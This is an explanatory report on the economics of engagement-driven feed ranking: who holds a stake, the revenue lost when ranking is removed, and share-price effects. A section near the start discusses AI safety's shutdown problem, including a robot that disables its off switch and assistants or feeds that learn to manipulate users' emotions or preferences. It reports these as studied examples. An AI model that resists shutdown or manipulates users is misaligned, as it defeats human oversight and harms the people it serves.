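# Who profits from engagement-driven recommender systems, and how shareholder, employee and pension stakes affect switching them off

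## The claim that financial stakes keep recommender systems running

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, using predictions learned from behaviour. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube fill their main feeds this way. These platforms earn most of their income from advertising, and they can sell more of it when people stay longer and come back more often. Critics blame the ranking for harms such as compulsive use among teenagers and political polarisation. Some also doubt that a company would give the ranking up even if it accepted the criticism, because too many people would lose money. This raises the question of who loses money when a company switches off a feed ranking that it has learned is harmful.

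### What the software does, and what "switching off" means

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov, in a conversation on the Sentinel blog, called a recommender system "a prosthetic for your attention". Nobody could watch all of YouTube's billions of videos to find the best, so the system narrows them to a handful. Engineers train a model on records of what people did. For each candidate video, the model estimates how likely the user is to click and how long they would watch. The platform combines such estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top.

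Engagement is the activity that these models predict and companies measure, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Companies target it partly because it is easy to record. In *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell warn that frequent use of a technology is different from benefiting from it. In their invented example, an email assistant gets better feedback when its advice makes users nervous, so it drifts towards making them more nervous.

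Switching off can mean any of four steps:

- The company removes personalised ranking, so that everyone gets a non-personalised feed, meaning one that does not depend on predictions about the individual user (newest first, for example).
- It makes the ranking off by default, and only users who ask for it get it.
- It leaves the ranking on and offers a way to turn it off.
- It keeps the system and drops one harmful signal from it, such as a prediction that happens to favour angry posts.

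The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, is relevant here mainly for the option to turn ranking off. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. The essay *Recommender systems need the tobacco treatment* says the Act gives users a right to opt out of personalised feeds, but that platforms hide the option and few people find it. It proposes making ranking off by default, with a warning for anyone who turns it on.

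People often use evidence about one of these steps to argue about another. If a platform adds an opt-out, one user in a hundred takes it, and revenue barely changes, we still know very little about revenue with the ranking off by default, because most people keep the setting they start with. A large loss in a trial that removed all personalised ranking also would not show that dropping a single signal is expensive. Trials that change the feed for only a few users also cannot show what creators would make without the ranking. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* describes these systems as full of feedback loops, in which creators make the material that they expect to find an audience and the ranking then distributes it. If only a few users get a newest-first feed, creators keep making posts for the ranking.

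### Who holds a stake

Founders and outside shareholders have the most visible stake. A founder's fortune may consist largely of shares in one company, so it falls almost in step with the share price. Some founders also have more votes per share than other shareholders, under a dual-class structure, and can decide themselves whether to switch the recommender system off. Most outside shareholders have fewer votes but can sell their shares more easily.

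Large technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares or rights to shares, through stock options and restricted stock units. The pay of the engineers and managers who work on the feed therefore depends partly on the company's value.

Savers are the most numerous group with a financial stake in recommender systems. Pension funds and index funds buy small stakes in most listed companies, so anyone with a retirement account in such a fund probably owns a small part of several platforms without having chosen to. Savers have no say in how a feed is designed, but their financial interest can still affect the argument through fund managers who vote the shares or politicians who worry about a fall in the market.

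### From a machine that resists to people who profit

The idea that a harmful system might be hard to switch off comes from AI safety, where it usually concerns the machine's own behaviour. Lecture slides by Russell give the standard example of a robot that must fetch coffee and therefore must disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. This follows even if the robot has no fear of death, since almost any fixed goal is easier to reach while the machine is running. In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) dismissed the reply that people can always switch such systems off, comparing it to a plan to beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves.

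His remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want. As he explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, such a machine has a "non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off, meaning that, by its own estimate, letting them do so never leaves it worse off. This is because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine is doing something unwanted.

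How serious the shutdown problem is for machines remains in dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing presentations of the problem, informal and formal, need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears about human survival. Shutdown is also physically difficult. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single off button, because powerful systems run across many computers.

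A feed ranking raises neither problem in the same form. The company owns the servers, its engineers can replace the ranking with a newest-first list, and nobody needs to suppose that the software plans to stop them. If the ranking stays on after the company has learned of a harm, people must be the reason. "Hard to switch off" then means that switching it off is costly for those who decide. This cost is a weaker obstacle than a machine that outthinks its operators, because courts can fine people and shareholders can sometimes outvote them.

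The closest research statement of this argument is in *TASRA*, under the heading "Willful indifference". Critch and Russell write that a company earning large profits from its present strategy may find it hard to abandon, even after some of its staff have noticed a risk. They make an exception for cases where outsiders might expose the problem or step in. In their fictional example, X-corp's automated A/B testing (trying out variants on users and keeping whichever scores best) finds that the company gains users when people create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Worried employees object, but the time never seems right for a major change. One of them brings in an outside auditor, who cannot make sense of the testing system and finds no fault. The story is a thought experiment and not evidence about any real company, but it illustrates how profit and repeated delay could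 keep a harmful system running without malice or highly capable AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls much the same thing indifference, and says it persists when a company keeps the benefits of its decisions and leaves the costs to society. Economists call such costs externalities. The paper's main example is the drug OxyContin, which its makers kept marketing after they learned of the addiction risk.

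Russell has made two further claims that people tend to conflate. The first, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that feed algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to change users so that their clicks become more predictable. He was more guarded in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, where he said that this happens in his mathematical models and that the companies hold the data needed to check it. The financial argument does not depend on this claim, because it requires only that the ranking raises engagement, whether by changing people's tastes or by serving the tastes they already have.

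Russell's other claim concerns corporations. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he told John Thornhill of the Financial Times, in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. On this view, society gave the industry a fixed objective, profit, and the industry, a machine with human components, has outwitted everyone else. Russell credits a version of the analogy to the computer scientist Danny Hillis. Both were talking about oil and coal. The column does not extend the comparison to social media companies, though that would be a natural step.

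Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against engagement-driven design. In a talk from early 2023, they described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. They said that engineers had set out only to maximise engagement, and that by the time the damage was visible, journalism, elections, national security and children's social lives all ran through the platforms. Harris said that the engagement economy had "entangled itself, which is why it's now so hard to regulate", and that he and Raskin wanted to act on newer AI before the same thing happened again. *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Center's summary of the talk, attributes the problem to "broken business models that encourage maximum engagement".

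Money plays some part in Harris's examples, but most of them describe dependence. He says a teenager without an Instagram account is left out and a journalist without Twitter has no audience. Both depend on the platform rather than its ranking, since their friends and readers would still be there if the feed showed the newest posts first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation using AI in finance, medicine or infrastructure can have the authority and the physical means to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Tested fallbacks make stopping easier. A feed can fall back on newest-first order, so disruption alone is a weaker reason to keep the ranking than it would be to keep an AI system running in a hospital. If the ranking is still hard to remove, lost income is a more likely explanation.

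The timing that worries Harris and Raskin has an older name, the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a new technology but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is too embedded to change easily. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies this to recommender systems, which it says have measurably increased polarisation. In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, treats social media as the familiar case of something nobody can turn off, and warns that AI may end up the same way.

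Of these writers, only Roko (2023) puts employees' money at the centre, and he was writing about a different kind of company, OpenAI. In *Why can't you just turn it off?*, posted two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, the pseudonymous blogger read the dismissal as an attempt to switch off an AI programme, which failed when the staff revolted and the board backed down. In his account, the staff defended the programme because it carried an "implied promise of riches" for them. Loyalty to Altman or anger at the board would also explain the revolt, and Roko could hardly have separated these motives while the crisis was still unfolding.

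If money is the obstacle to switching off recommender systems, the remedy is to change firms' financial incentives. Harris (2024) calls this the only cure in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), he imagines a future in which a trillion-dollar lawsuit modelled on the tobacco cases has ended the engagement business. Actual litigation has been more modest, though it had produced a settlement by August 2026.

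The companies describe their feeds very differently. In *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, grouped *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which Harris appears, with other "dystopian depictions" of the company. The financial argument has to do better than a rival explanation, that users may simply prefer a ranked feed to an unsorted one. If they do, a company would keep the ranking even if nobody who worked there owned a share.

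### Five links from ranking to decision

The claim is that engagement-driven ranking increases revenue, higher revenue raises the share price, a higher share price makes people with a stake in the company wealthier, and this personal gain influences the decision to keep the system running. Any of these steps can be false even if the others are true.

The claim first requires that personalised ranking hold attention that the alternative would lose, and that the loss last after users have got used to the change. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* states as a structural fact that a social network has an interest in showing people whatever they are most likely to click on and share, and whatever keeps them on the platform. The amount of attention at stake depends on which of the four kinds of switching off the company is considering.

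The extra attention must then earn revenue, and engagement and profit must move together over years as well as over the few weeks of an A/B test. The economist Mariana Mazzucato and a co-author argue on interest.co.nz that these tests can mislead companies. A test may show that more advertisements in a feed raise profit while few users leave, but miss the new users who never join.

The share price will fall only if investors notice the change, expect the revenue loss to last, and think it outweighs what the company gains, such as a lower risk of fines and lawsuits. A company that drops a harmful signal the month before a trial might see its shares rise.

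How much a person loses when engagement falls depends on how much they have invested in the company. A rough formula for the loss is L = H × e × r × p, where H is the value of the holding, e the share of engagement lost, r the percentage fall in revenue for each per cent of engagement lost, and p the percentage fall in the share price for each per cent of revenue lost. With invented values of 5 per cent for e, 0.5 for r and 1 for p, the shares fall by 2.5 per cent. A founder with $10 billion in shares then loses $250 million, an employee with $400,000 in shares loses $10,000, and a saver with $100,000 in a fund that keeps 2 per cent of its money in the company loses $50. Different values of e, r and p would change all three losses by the same factor, so the founder would still lose 25,000 times as much as the employee.

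The last link is the decision. The person with the stake must also have power over the ranking and use it because of the stake. *Meta vs. Users*, a chapter of the online textbook *Social Media, Ethics, and Automation*, gives the common view that fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of those whose money or company one manages, drives Meta's decisions towards maximum profit for shareholders. Every shareholder's stake would then matter, including the saver's. But this view holds only if the law leaves directors so little discretion, or if they believe it does. A manager with no shares might also keep the ranking on because her bonus or next promotion depends on time spent in the app, a financial incentive that doesn't involve the stock market.

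## How ranking earns money, and what is lost when it is turned off

How much money a feed ranking earns depends on how much more attention it holds than a plainer feed would, and on how much advertising income the platform gets from that extra attention. Platforms have measured the attention many times but have published very little about the income, so outsiders mostly have to estimate the income from time spent.

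### How a platform scores posts

When someone opens a feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. X, the former Twitter, describes two sources in the notes to its ranking code: accounts that the user follows, and a search across the whole platform for other posts. The company released this code on 20 January 2026, as the trade site PPC Land reported. A model then predicts what the user would do with each post, such as like it, reply to it or share it. The software multiplies the probability of each action by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

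score(u, i) = w₁ × P₁(u, i) + w₂ × P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(u, i)

P₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action 1 on post i, and w₁ is the weight on that action. Some actions count against a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that in a formula Twitter published earlier, a predicted click on "not interested in this tweet" counted heavily against a post. It also notes that platforms change their weights often.

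Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 15 for a comment and −50 for hiding the post (all the numbers here are invented). A holiday photo has a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a comment and a 0.1 per cent chance of being hidden, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.20. A political quarrel has chances of 4, 3 and 0.2 per cent, so it scores 0.04 + 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.39 and appears above the photo. If the company sets the weight on comments to zero, the photo scores 0.05 and the quarrel −0.06, so the photo moves ahead. Dropping a signal can therefore mean changing a single weight while the model stays in place.

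Real ranking systems typically have a weighted sum of this kind at their core, but many add hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some of these terms push down clickbait, spam or nudity regardless of predicted engagement. A company that removes its ranking may therefore remove some protection against such content, unless it keeps those filters.

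### From time spent to revenue

A platform that lives on advertising earns

revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

This identity is true by definition. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each term can differ between types of user. The paper puts advertising at more than 97 per cent of Meta's revenue.

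Suppose a platform has a million daily users who each spend half an hour on it and see 60 advertisements an hour, and it earns half a cent per advertisement. Its daily revenue is 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 60 × $0.005 = $150,000. If a change to the feed cuts time spent by 10 per cent and nothing else changes, daily revenue also falls by 10 per cent, to $135,000. In the formula for personal losses given earlier, r, the percentage fall in revenue for each per cent of engagement lost, is then 1.

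The other terms may well change, though. The company decides how many advertisements to show, and users seem to care surprisingly little. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 Facebook users in the United States to install a browser extension. Advertising made up about 13 per cent of what they saw in their feeds. When the extension hid enough advertisements to cut that share by 82 per cent, people spent only 6 per cent more time on Facebook. The paper also cites a nine-year experiment on Facebook in which 10 per cent more advertising lowered time spent by a little under 1 per cent (an elasticity of 0.094).

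On that figure, the imaginary platform could recover its whole loss and return to roughly $150,000 in revenue by showing about 12 per cent more advertisements per hour, which would reduce the time people spend on it by about 1 per cent. This is probably too optimistic. If extra advertisements reduced use so little, the company would already be showing them. Advertisers may pay less for each additional one, and users who have just lost a feed they liked may be less patient than the people in these experiments. Still, a platform has some room to recover lost revenue, and r could be well below 1.

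Ranking posts is also separate from targeting advertisements, so a feed can show posts newest first and still carry advertisements picked for each user. In the same experiment, the extension left the ranking in place for a second group but swapped each user's advertisements for ones that Facebook had originally shown to other people. These users clicked on fewer advertisements and, in the long run, spent 13 per cent less time on Facebook. Losing the targeting would therefore reduce time spent and, most likely, the price per advertisement. A company that switches off only the ranking of posts keeps the targeting, although it may have fewer likes and clicks to target with. X publishes code for both, and its update of 15 May added components for advertisements alongside those that find and score posts (X, 2026).

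### Trials that removed the ranking

Facebook has tested unranked feeds since at least 2014. That year an internal report found that when users could turn the ranking off, they spent less time on the site and posted and interacted less, according to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), a summary of press reports on leaked documents.

The best-known internal test began in February 2018. A researcher almost completely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05 per cent of users, or around a million people if the share applies to the 2.1 billion who then used Facebook each month. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the test from leaked documents, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reproduces the main findings. Engagement dropped significantly. People hid 50 per cent more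 posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow. They also scrolled for longer in search of something interesting, saw more advertisements as they did so and brought in more revenue.

This result seems to count against the claim that ranking stays on because it makes money. Techdirt argued that a company interested only in profit should consider turning ranking off, but conceded that annoyed users might eventually leave. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook document, perhaps about the same test, that gives more reason for caution. Users with a semi-chronological feed spent 3 per cent less time on Facebook after ten days, and their time on the site was still falling when the experiment stopped.

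Users can see more advertisements while spending less time on a platform, because advertisements sit between posts and bored users scroll faster. If people spend 3 per cent less time but scroll past 10 per cent more posts per minute (an invented figure), they see 0.97 × 1.10 = 1.067 times as many advertisements, or nearly 7 per cent more. At that scrolling speed, the gain disappears once time spent falls by about 9 per cent.

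In an internal presentation from May 2018, a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and said that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook disables it, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The same employee thought that ranking had a social downside. Because it hides posts from people whom users hardly care about, users have little reason not to add them as friends, and they share less that is personal when such people are in their audience. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

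*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), published in Science, describes a longer test, in which Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed during the 2020 American election campaign. Over the following three months, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the lost time went to TikTok, YouTube and other sites. The new feed had no measurable effect on political polarisation.

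Other researchers later disputed what this study shows, because Facebook changed its ordinary ranking during the trial. The New York Times described one of the changes in *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*. Several days after the vote, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to secret internal scores for the quality of news publishers. The comparison group therefore saw an unusually cautious feed for part of the study. This matters most for the findings on misinformation and political attitudes, and much less for those on time spent. If the emergency ranking held less attention than the usual one, though, the measured losses would be slightly too small.

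Twitter ran the longest of these comparisons. When it moved to a ranked timeline in 2016, it left a randomly chosen group of users on a chronological one. According to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, these users saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. If Twitter placed advertisements at fixed intervals between posts, they also saw about 38 per cent fewer advertisements. This is the opposite of Facebook's 2018 result, and it comes from a test that had been running for years. Staff from several other platforms told the workshop about similar long-term experiments, in which users with chronological feeds spent substantially less time and came back less often for as long as the companies kept measuring.

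*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest field evidence, from X under Elon Musk. The researchers randomly gave active American users (4,965 people, according to Nature Asia) either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, held more conservative policy priorities and more often followed conservative activists. Moving in the other direction did little to change people's opinions or the accounts they followed. People who leave the ranked feed therefore keep a list of accounts that the ranking helped to build. Trials of this kind do not show how engaging a chronological feed would be for people who had never had a ranked one.

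A smaller audit of Twitter/X, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), similarly found that participants liked, commented on and retweeted more posts with the algorithmic timeline than with the chronological one. It found no significant difference for posts that linked to news.

None of these studies can show why people spend more time with a ranked feed. The posts that users hid in Facebook's 2018 test suggest that many of them found the unranked feed worse. Companies may therefore keep ranking both because users prefer it and because it earns more money. A feed can do harm even if it is more pleasant on the whole and more profitable.

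### Trials that kept the ranking but changed it

Smaller changes have usually led to much smaller losses. Facebook once gave angry reactions a heavy weight in its scores, then cut that weight to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and a leaked document reported no effect on their activity. Giving weight to angry reactions seems to have done harm without any commercial benefit.

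Other ranking signals do keep people coming back. The New York Times article describes a test in which Facebook demoted posts that users were likely to call "bad for the world". People then opened Facebook less often, but a weaker version of the demotion did not have this effect.

Facebook's largest publicly reported loss of time from a ranking change came in late 2017, when it ranked viral videos lower. Time on Facebook fell by about 50 million hours a day, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Time Spent Falls, Daily Users Decline In North America*. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Fortune (2018) reported that revenue and profit kept climbing. Growth in the other terms of the identity can therefore hide a loss of time completely, though revenue might have climbed faster without that loss. Zuckerberg suggested that the remaining time would be worth more,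 because people who care about something are "willing to see ads to experience it".

Outside researchers can now run such tests without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes software that reorders a person's feed as they view it. The researchers tried it on 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and hostility to the other party.

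*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five replacement rankings, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news. Three of the ten main outcomes chosen in advance showed statistically significant effects: polarisation, positive user experiences and active time on the platform. According to its subtitle, the reduction in polarisation came "without Sacrificing Engagement". If that holds across a whole platform, a company has options beyond its existing ranking and a newest-first feed, and could remove much of what critics object to while keeping most of the user time it sells.

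### Why short tests can mislead

According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch and may then keep a holdout for six to twelve months. A one-week test can understate the loss from removing ranking, because people keep opening an app out of habit for a while after it becomes duller. Facebook's 3 per cent loss after ten days and 20 per cent loss over three months fit this pattern, although the two experiments used different users and possibly different feeds.

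A short test can also make bad material look more valuable than it is. Facebook kept one group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms, which let more clickbait through. After a month, these users were slightly more active than others, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active. YouTube found much the same when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had overtaken the holdout group's. In 2012, YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back.

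These reversals come from changes that improved a ranked feed, and they do not extend to removing ranking altogether. When platforms tested chronological feeds for months or years, the losses persisted.

Showing fewer advertisements also increases use, but not enough to make up for the lost revenue. In the browser-extension experiment, the effect of hiding advertisements was still small after nineteen weeks. With the elasticity from the nine-year experiment, a platform that shows 10 per cent fewer advertisements gains less than 1 per cent in time spent on it and loses about 9 per cent of its revenue. From the company's point of view, clickbait is a better candidate for removal than advertising.

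Even a very long trial can miss some effects if it covers few users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on the people who viewed them, not on those who make posts or on the viewers' friends. If everyone lost the ranking, each person's friends would also spend less time on the platform and write fewer replies, so the total loss could exceed what the trial found. Creators would adapt too, with unclear effects. An account in a newest-first feed can get more exposure by posting more often, so users might be flooded with posts, but creators would also have less reason to write the bait that the ranking rewards.

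*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) includes this advantage for frequent posters in a simulation that gives every user a chronological feed. The simulation treats users as following the accounts they have recently engaged with. It assumes they see those accounts in proportion to how much each one posts, so an account that posts twice as often as another gets twice the exposure to the same follower.

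*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models competing creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks. Both raise engagement, and tricks take less effort, but users dislike them and ignore a post whose tricks outweigh its quality. For a fixed stock of posts, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement. Once creators adapt their posts to the ranking, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. In some cases users are worse off than with random recommendations. The result shows only a possibility, because companies cannot observe quality directly and so cannot fully achieve the quality ranking used for comparison. But it gives a reason to doubt that the ranking that wins an A/B test is always the most profitable.

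The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had earlier worked with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan on a different gap, between what people do and what they want. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which continues whenever the next item is tempting, and a deliberate side, which would stop once the feed is worth less than doing something else. Time on the platform can then rise because the posts are better or because they are harder to resist, and the company cannot tell which from time spent alone. A user who foresees a long session and later regret may decide not to open the app at all. Immorlica and colleagues use the same distinction in an example where a video maker can either offer more that is worth watching or increase the video's "moreishness".

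In this model, a newest-first feed could reduce the time users spend on the platform and leave them better off. It would still cost the company money as long as the people who cannot resist keep coming back, so profit and user welfare need not align, even in the long run.

### Attention rents

Mariana Mazzucato and Ilan Strauss coined the term "algorithmic attention rents" for the income a platform can draw from its power over what people see. In economics, rent is income beyond what a business would need to keep operating in a competitive market. A platform can steer users' attention towards whatever pays it best, and away from what they or the creators would have chosen, until enough users or creators leave.

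This is consistent with the finding that users hardly react to the amount of advertising, and with how Facebook seems to distribute advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the daily variation in advertising load came from lasting differences between users, which suggests that the platform consistently shows some people more advertising than others. In their model, a company maximises its profit by showing the most advertisements to the users who mind them least.

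However, they see no sign that the advertising model depends on exploiting users. In their simulations, a platform that charged a subscription would make about as much profit as one funded by advertising, and users would be worse off, because people object far more to paying money than to seeing advertisements. But the simulations compare two ways of making money from the same posts, and do not test whether the ranking of those posts serves users. That is the other half of the argument about attention rents, and the models of clickbait and temptation leave room for doubt about it.

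Shareholders would lose money if ranking were switched off, but if part of the revenue from ranking is rent, not all of that loss is a loss to society. Some of the value would go to users, who would regain time they would rather spend elsewhere, or to the other sites and creators they turn to.

### How much revenue each step puts at risk

The trials on Facebook and Instagram allow a rough estimate of the revenue lost by removing personalised ranking altogether. If advertisements per hour and the price per advertisement stay the same, a 10 to 20 per cent fall in time spent reduces revenue by the same percentage. The company, then called Facebook, took in about $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertising, so it would have lost between $9 billion and $17 billion a year. Twitter's figure of 38 per cent fewer posts suggests that another platform might lose more. People saw more advertisements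 in Facebook's 2018 test, which suggests that revenue might fall less at first, or even rise. No company has published the revenue effect of a long trial.

If the ranking is off by default, the loss depends on how many people turn it back on. The closest evidence comes from another Instagram and Facebook setting, which hides the number of likes. According to an internal Meta document made public in a court case and cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72 per cent of people hid the counts when they were shown by default, while 35 per cent kept them hidden when that was the default. The default made a large difference, but about two-thirds of people still turned the counts back on. If 35 per cent of people kept a newest-first feed, and the time they spent fell by 20 per cent, total time spent would fall by 7 per cent. The heaviest users might be the first to restore the ranking, which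 would make the loss smaller.

An option to turn the ranking off costs least of the steps that touch the whole feed, because few people use it. Research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of the algorithmic feed at between 1 and 10 per cent. If each of them saw 38 per cent fewer posts, the total would fall by between 0.4 and 4 per cent. People who choose a chronological feed probably like it better than people who receive one by lot, so even this may be too high. (Take-up of the opt-outs that the law now requires comes later.)

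There is no general figure for what a company loses when it turns off a single ranking signal. Facebook could stop counting angry reactions with no visible loss of activity, but when it demoted viral videos, use fell by 50 million hours a day. A company would have to test each signal separately, for long enough to see whether an early loss reverses, and then work out the effect on advertising, which outsiders cannot do.

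Most of these figures also describe feeds that no longer exist. In 2018 and 2020, Facebook users mainly saw posts from friends and pages they followed, and a newest-first feed could show most of the same posts in a different order. Feeds now contain many more posts from strangers, which only a recommender system can find. Meta told investors in late 2024 that improvements to its AI had raised time spent by 8 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Instagram (Cuthbertson, 2024, *Instagram And Facebook See Uplift From Increased AI Use*). If those claims are right, ranking is worth more today than the older trials suggest. It may be worth most to TikTok and YouTube, where people watch many videos from accounts they have never followed, but none of the trials that removed ranking covered either platform.

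## How share prices react when ranking or engagement changes

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. If a change to the feed lowers revenue, the effect on the share price depends on how much of the lost revenue comes out of profit and how long investors expect the loss to last.

### From lost revenue to lost market value

Most of a platform's costs, such as data centres and engineers, stay the same when people spend less time on it. Shorter visits save the company little beyond some electricity and computing, so lost revenue comes almost entirely out of profit. Because profit is smaller than revenue, it falls by a larger percentage, an effect economists call operating leverage.

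For 2025, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion and an operating profit of about $83 billion, which leaves costs of about $118 billion. Suppose a change to the ranking costs it 5 per cent of its revenue, or $10 billion a year. The example also assumes that:

- the loss is permanent;
- costs do not fall at all;
- tax takes 17 per cent of profit, the rate that Meta (2026) gave for the third quarter of 2026 without a large legal charge;
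- investors value the company at 19 times its yearly profit, both before and after. Bloomberg gave this multiple of expected earnings for Meta in October 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), a blog post.

| $ billion | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 201 | 191 | −5% |
| Costs | 118 | 118 | 0 |
| Operating profit | 83 | 73 | −12% |
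| Profit after tax | 69 | 61 | −12% |
| Market value | 1,310 | 1,155 | −12% |

In the formula for personal losses given earlier, p was the percentage fall in the share price for each per cent of revenue lost, and the example there used an invented value of 1. Meta's accounts suggest about 2.4. More generally,

p = (1 − s) / m

where m is operating profit as a share of revenue (41 per cent here) and s is the share of the lost revenue that the company makes up by cutting costs. If Meta could save 20 cents for every dollar of revenue it lost, p would be 1.9.

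The trials on Facebook and Instagram suggested that removing personalised ranking might cost Meta 10 to 20 per cent of its revenue, if nothing else about the advertising changed. With p at 2.4, the share price would fall by 2.4 times as much, or 24 to 48 per cent. The fall would probably be smaller, because Meta would presumably respond by showing more advertisements and cutting costs.

If revenue recovered after a year, shareholders would lose only about $8 billion in profit after tax, or 0.6 per cent of the company's value. The permanent loss in the example costs them nearly $160 billion. Likewise, a company that has to choose between paying a $10 billion fine once and losing $10 billion of revenue every year has a strong financial reason to pay the fine. Fines would give it a financial reason to change the feed only if they were far larger or were repeated until it did.

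A fixed multiple also leaves out changes in expected growth. In the simplest valuation formula, V = E / (k − g), V is the company's value, E is next year's profit, k is the yearly return investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect profit to grow for ever. A multiple of 19 implies that k − g is about 5.3 per cent. If a duller feed lowered expected growth by one percentage point, the multiple would drop to about 16 and the company would lose 16 per cent of its value before its revenue had fallen. The formula is crude, since it assumes the company pays out all its profit, but it explains why a small drop in user numbers can cause a large fall in the share price.

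### The event-study method

Researchers use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement came from a particular piece of news. They first look at daily prices over some months before the news, to see how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's actual return on the day and Rₘ is the market's. The part in brackets is the share's expected return given the market's movement, where β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. Suppose β is 1.2, α is zero and the market falls by 1 per cent. The expected return is −1.2 per cent, so if the share rises by 0.5 per cent, its abnormal return is +1.7 per cent. Researchers compare this with the share's ordinary unexplained movements. If those are often around 2 per cent a day, a result of 1.7 per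 cent could easily be chance.

The method captures only surprises, so if investors already expect a ranking change, the price may hardly move on the day the company announces it. A bigger problem is that several pieces of news often arrive together. Subtracting the market's return removes the effect of market-wide movements, but not the effect of other news about the company that day. Quarterly results days are a poor time to look for the effect of a ranking change because platforms usually publish their user numbers alongside revenue, profit and spending plans.

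### The ranking change of January 2018

Facebook's announcement of 11 January 2018 largely avoids this problem, because the company published no results that day. After the American market closed, Mark Zuckerberg said that News Feed would favour posts that prompt conversation between friends and family over posts from businesses and publishers. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The next day the shares fell by about 4.5 per cent, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 0.7 per cent. If β is 1 and α is zero, the abnormal return is about −5 per cent.

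Facebook's operating profit was then about half its revenue, so p would have been about 2. A 5 per cent fall therefore suggests that investors expected the change to cost about 2.5 per cent of revenue permanently. The actual cost may have been higher or lower. Some investors may also have read the announcement as a sign of other trouble, such as pressure from politicians.

On 31 January, Facebook disclosed how much time on the site it had lost by demoting viral videos. The shares dropped in after-hours trading, then closed more than 3 per cent higher the next day in a flat market. Facebook had also reported that quarterly revenue was up 47 per cent and the average price per advertisement up 43 per cent. An event study of that day gives a positive abnormal return, but this is not evidence that investors liked the loss of time, because the revenue and advertising results could explain the rise.

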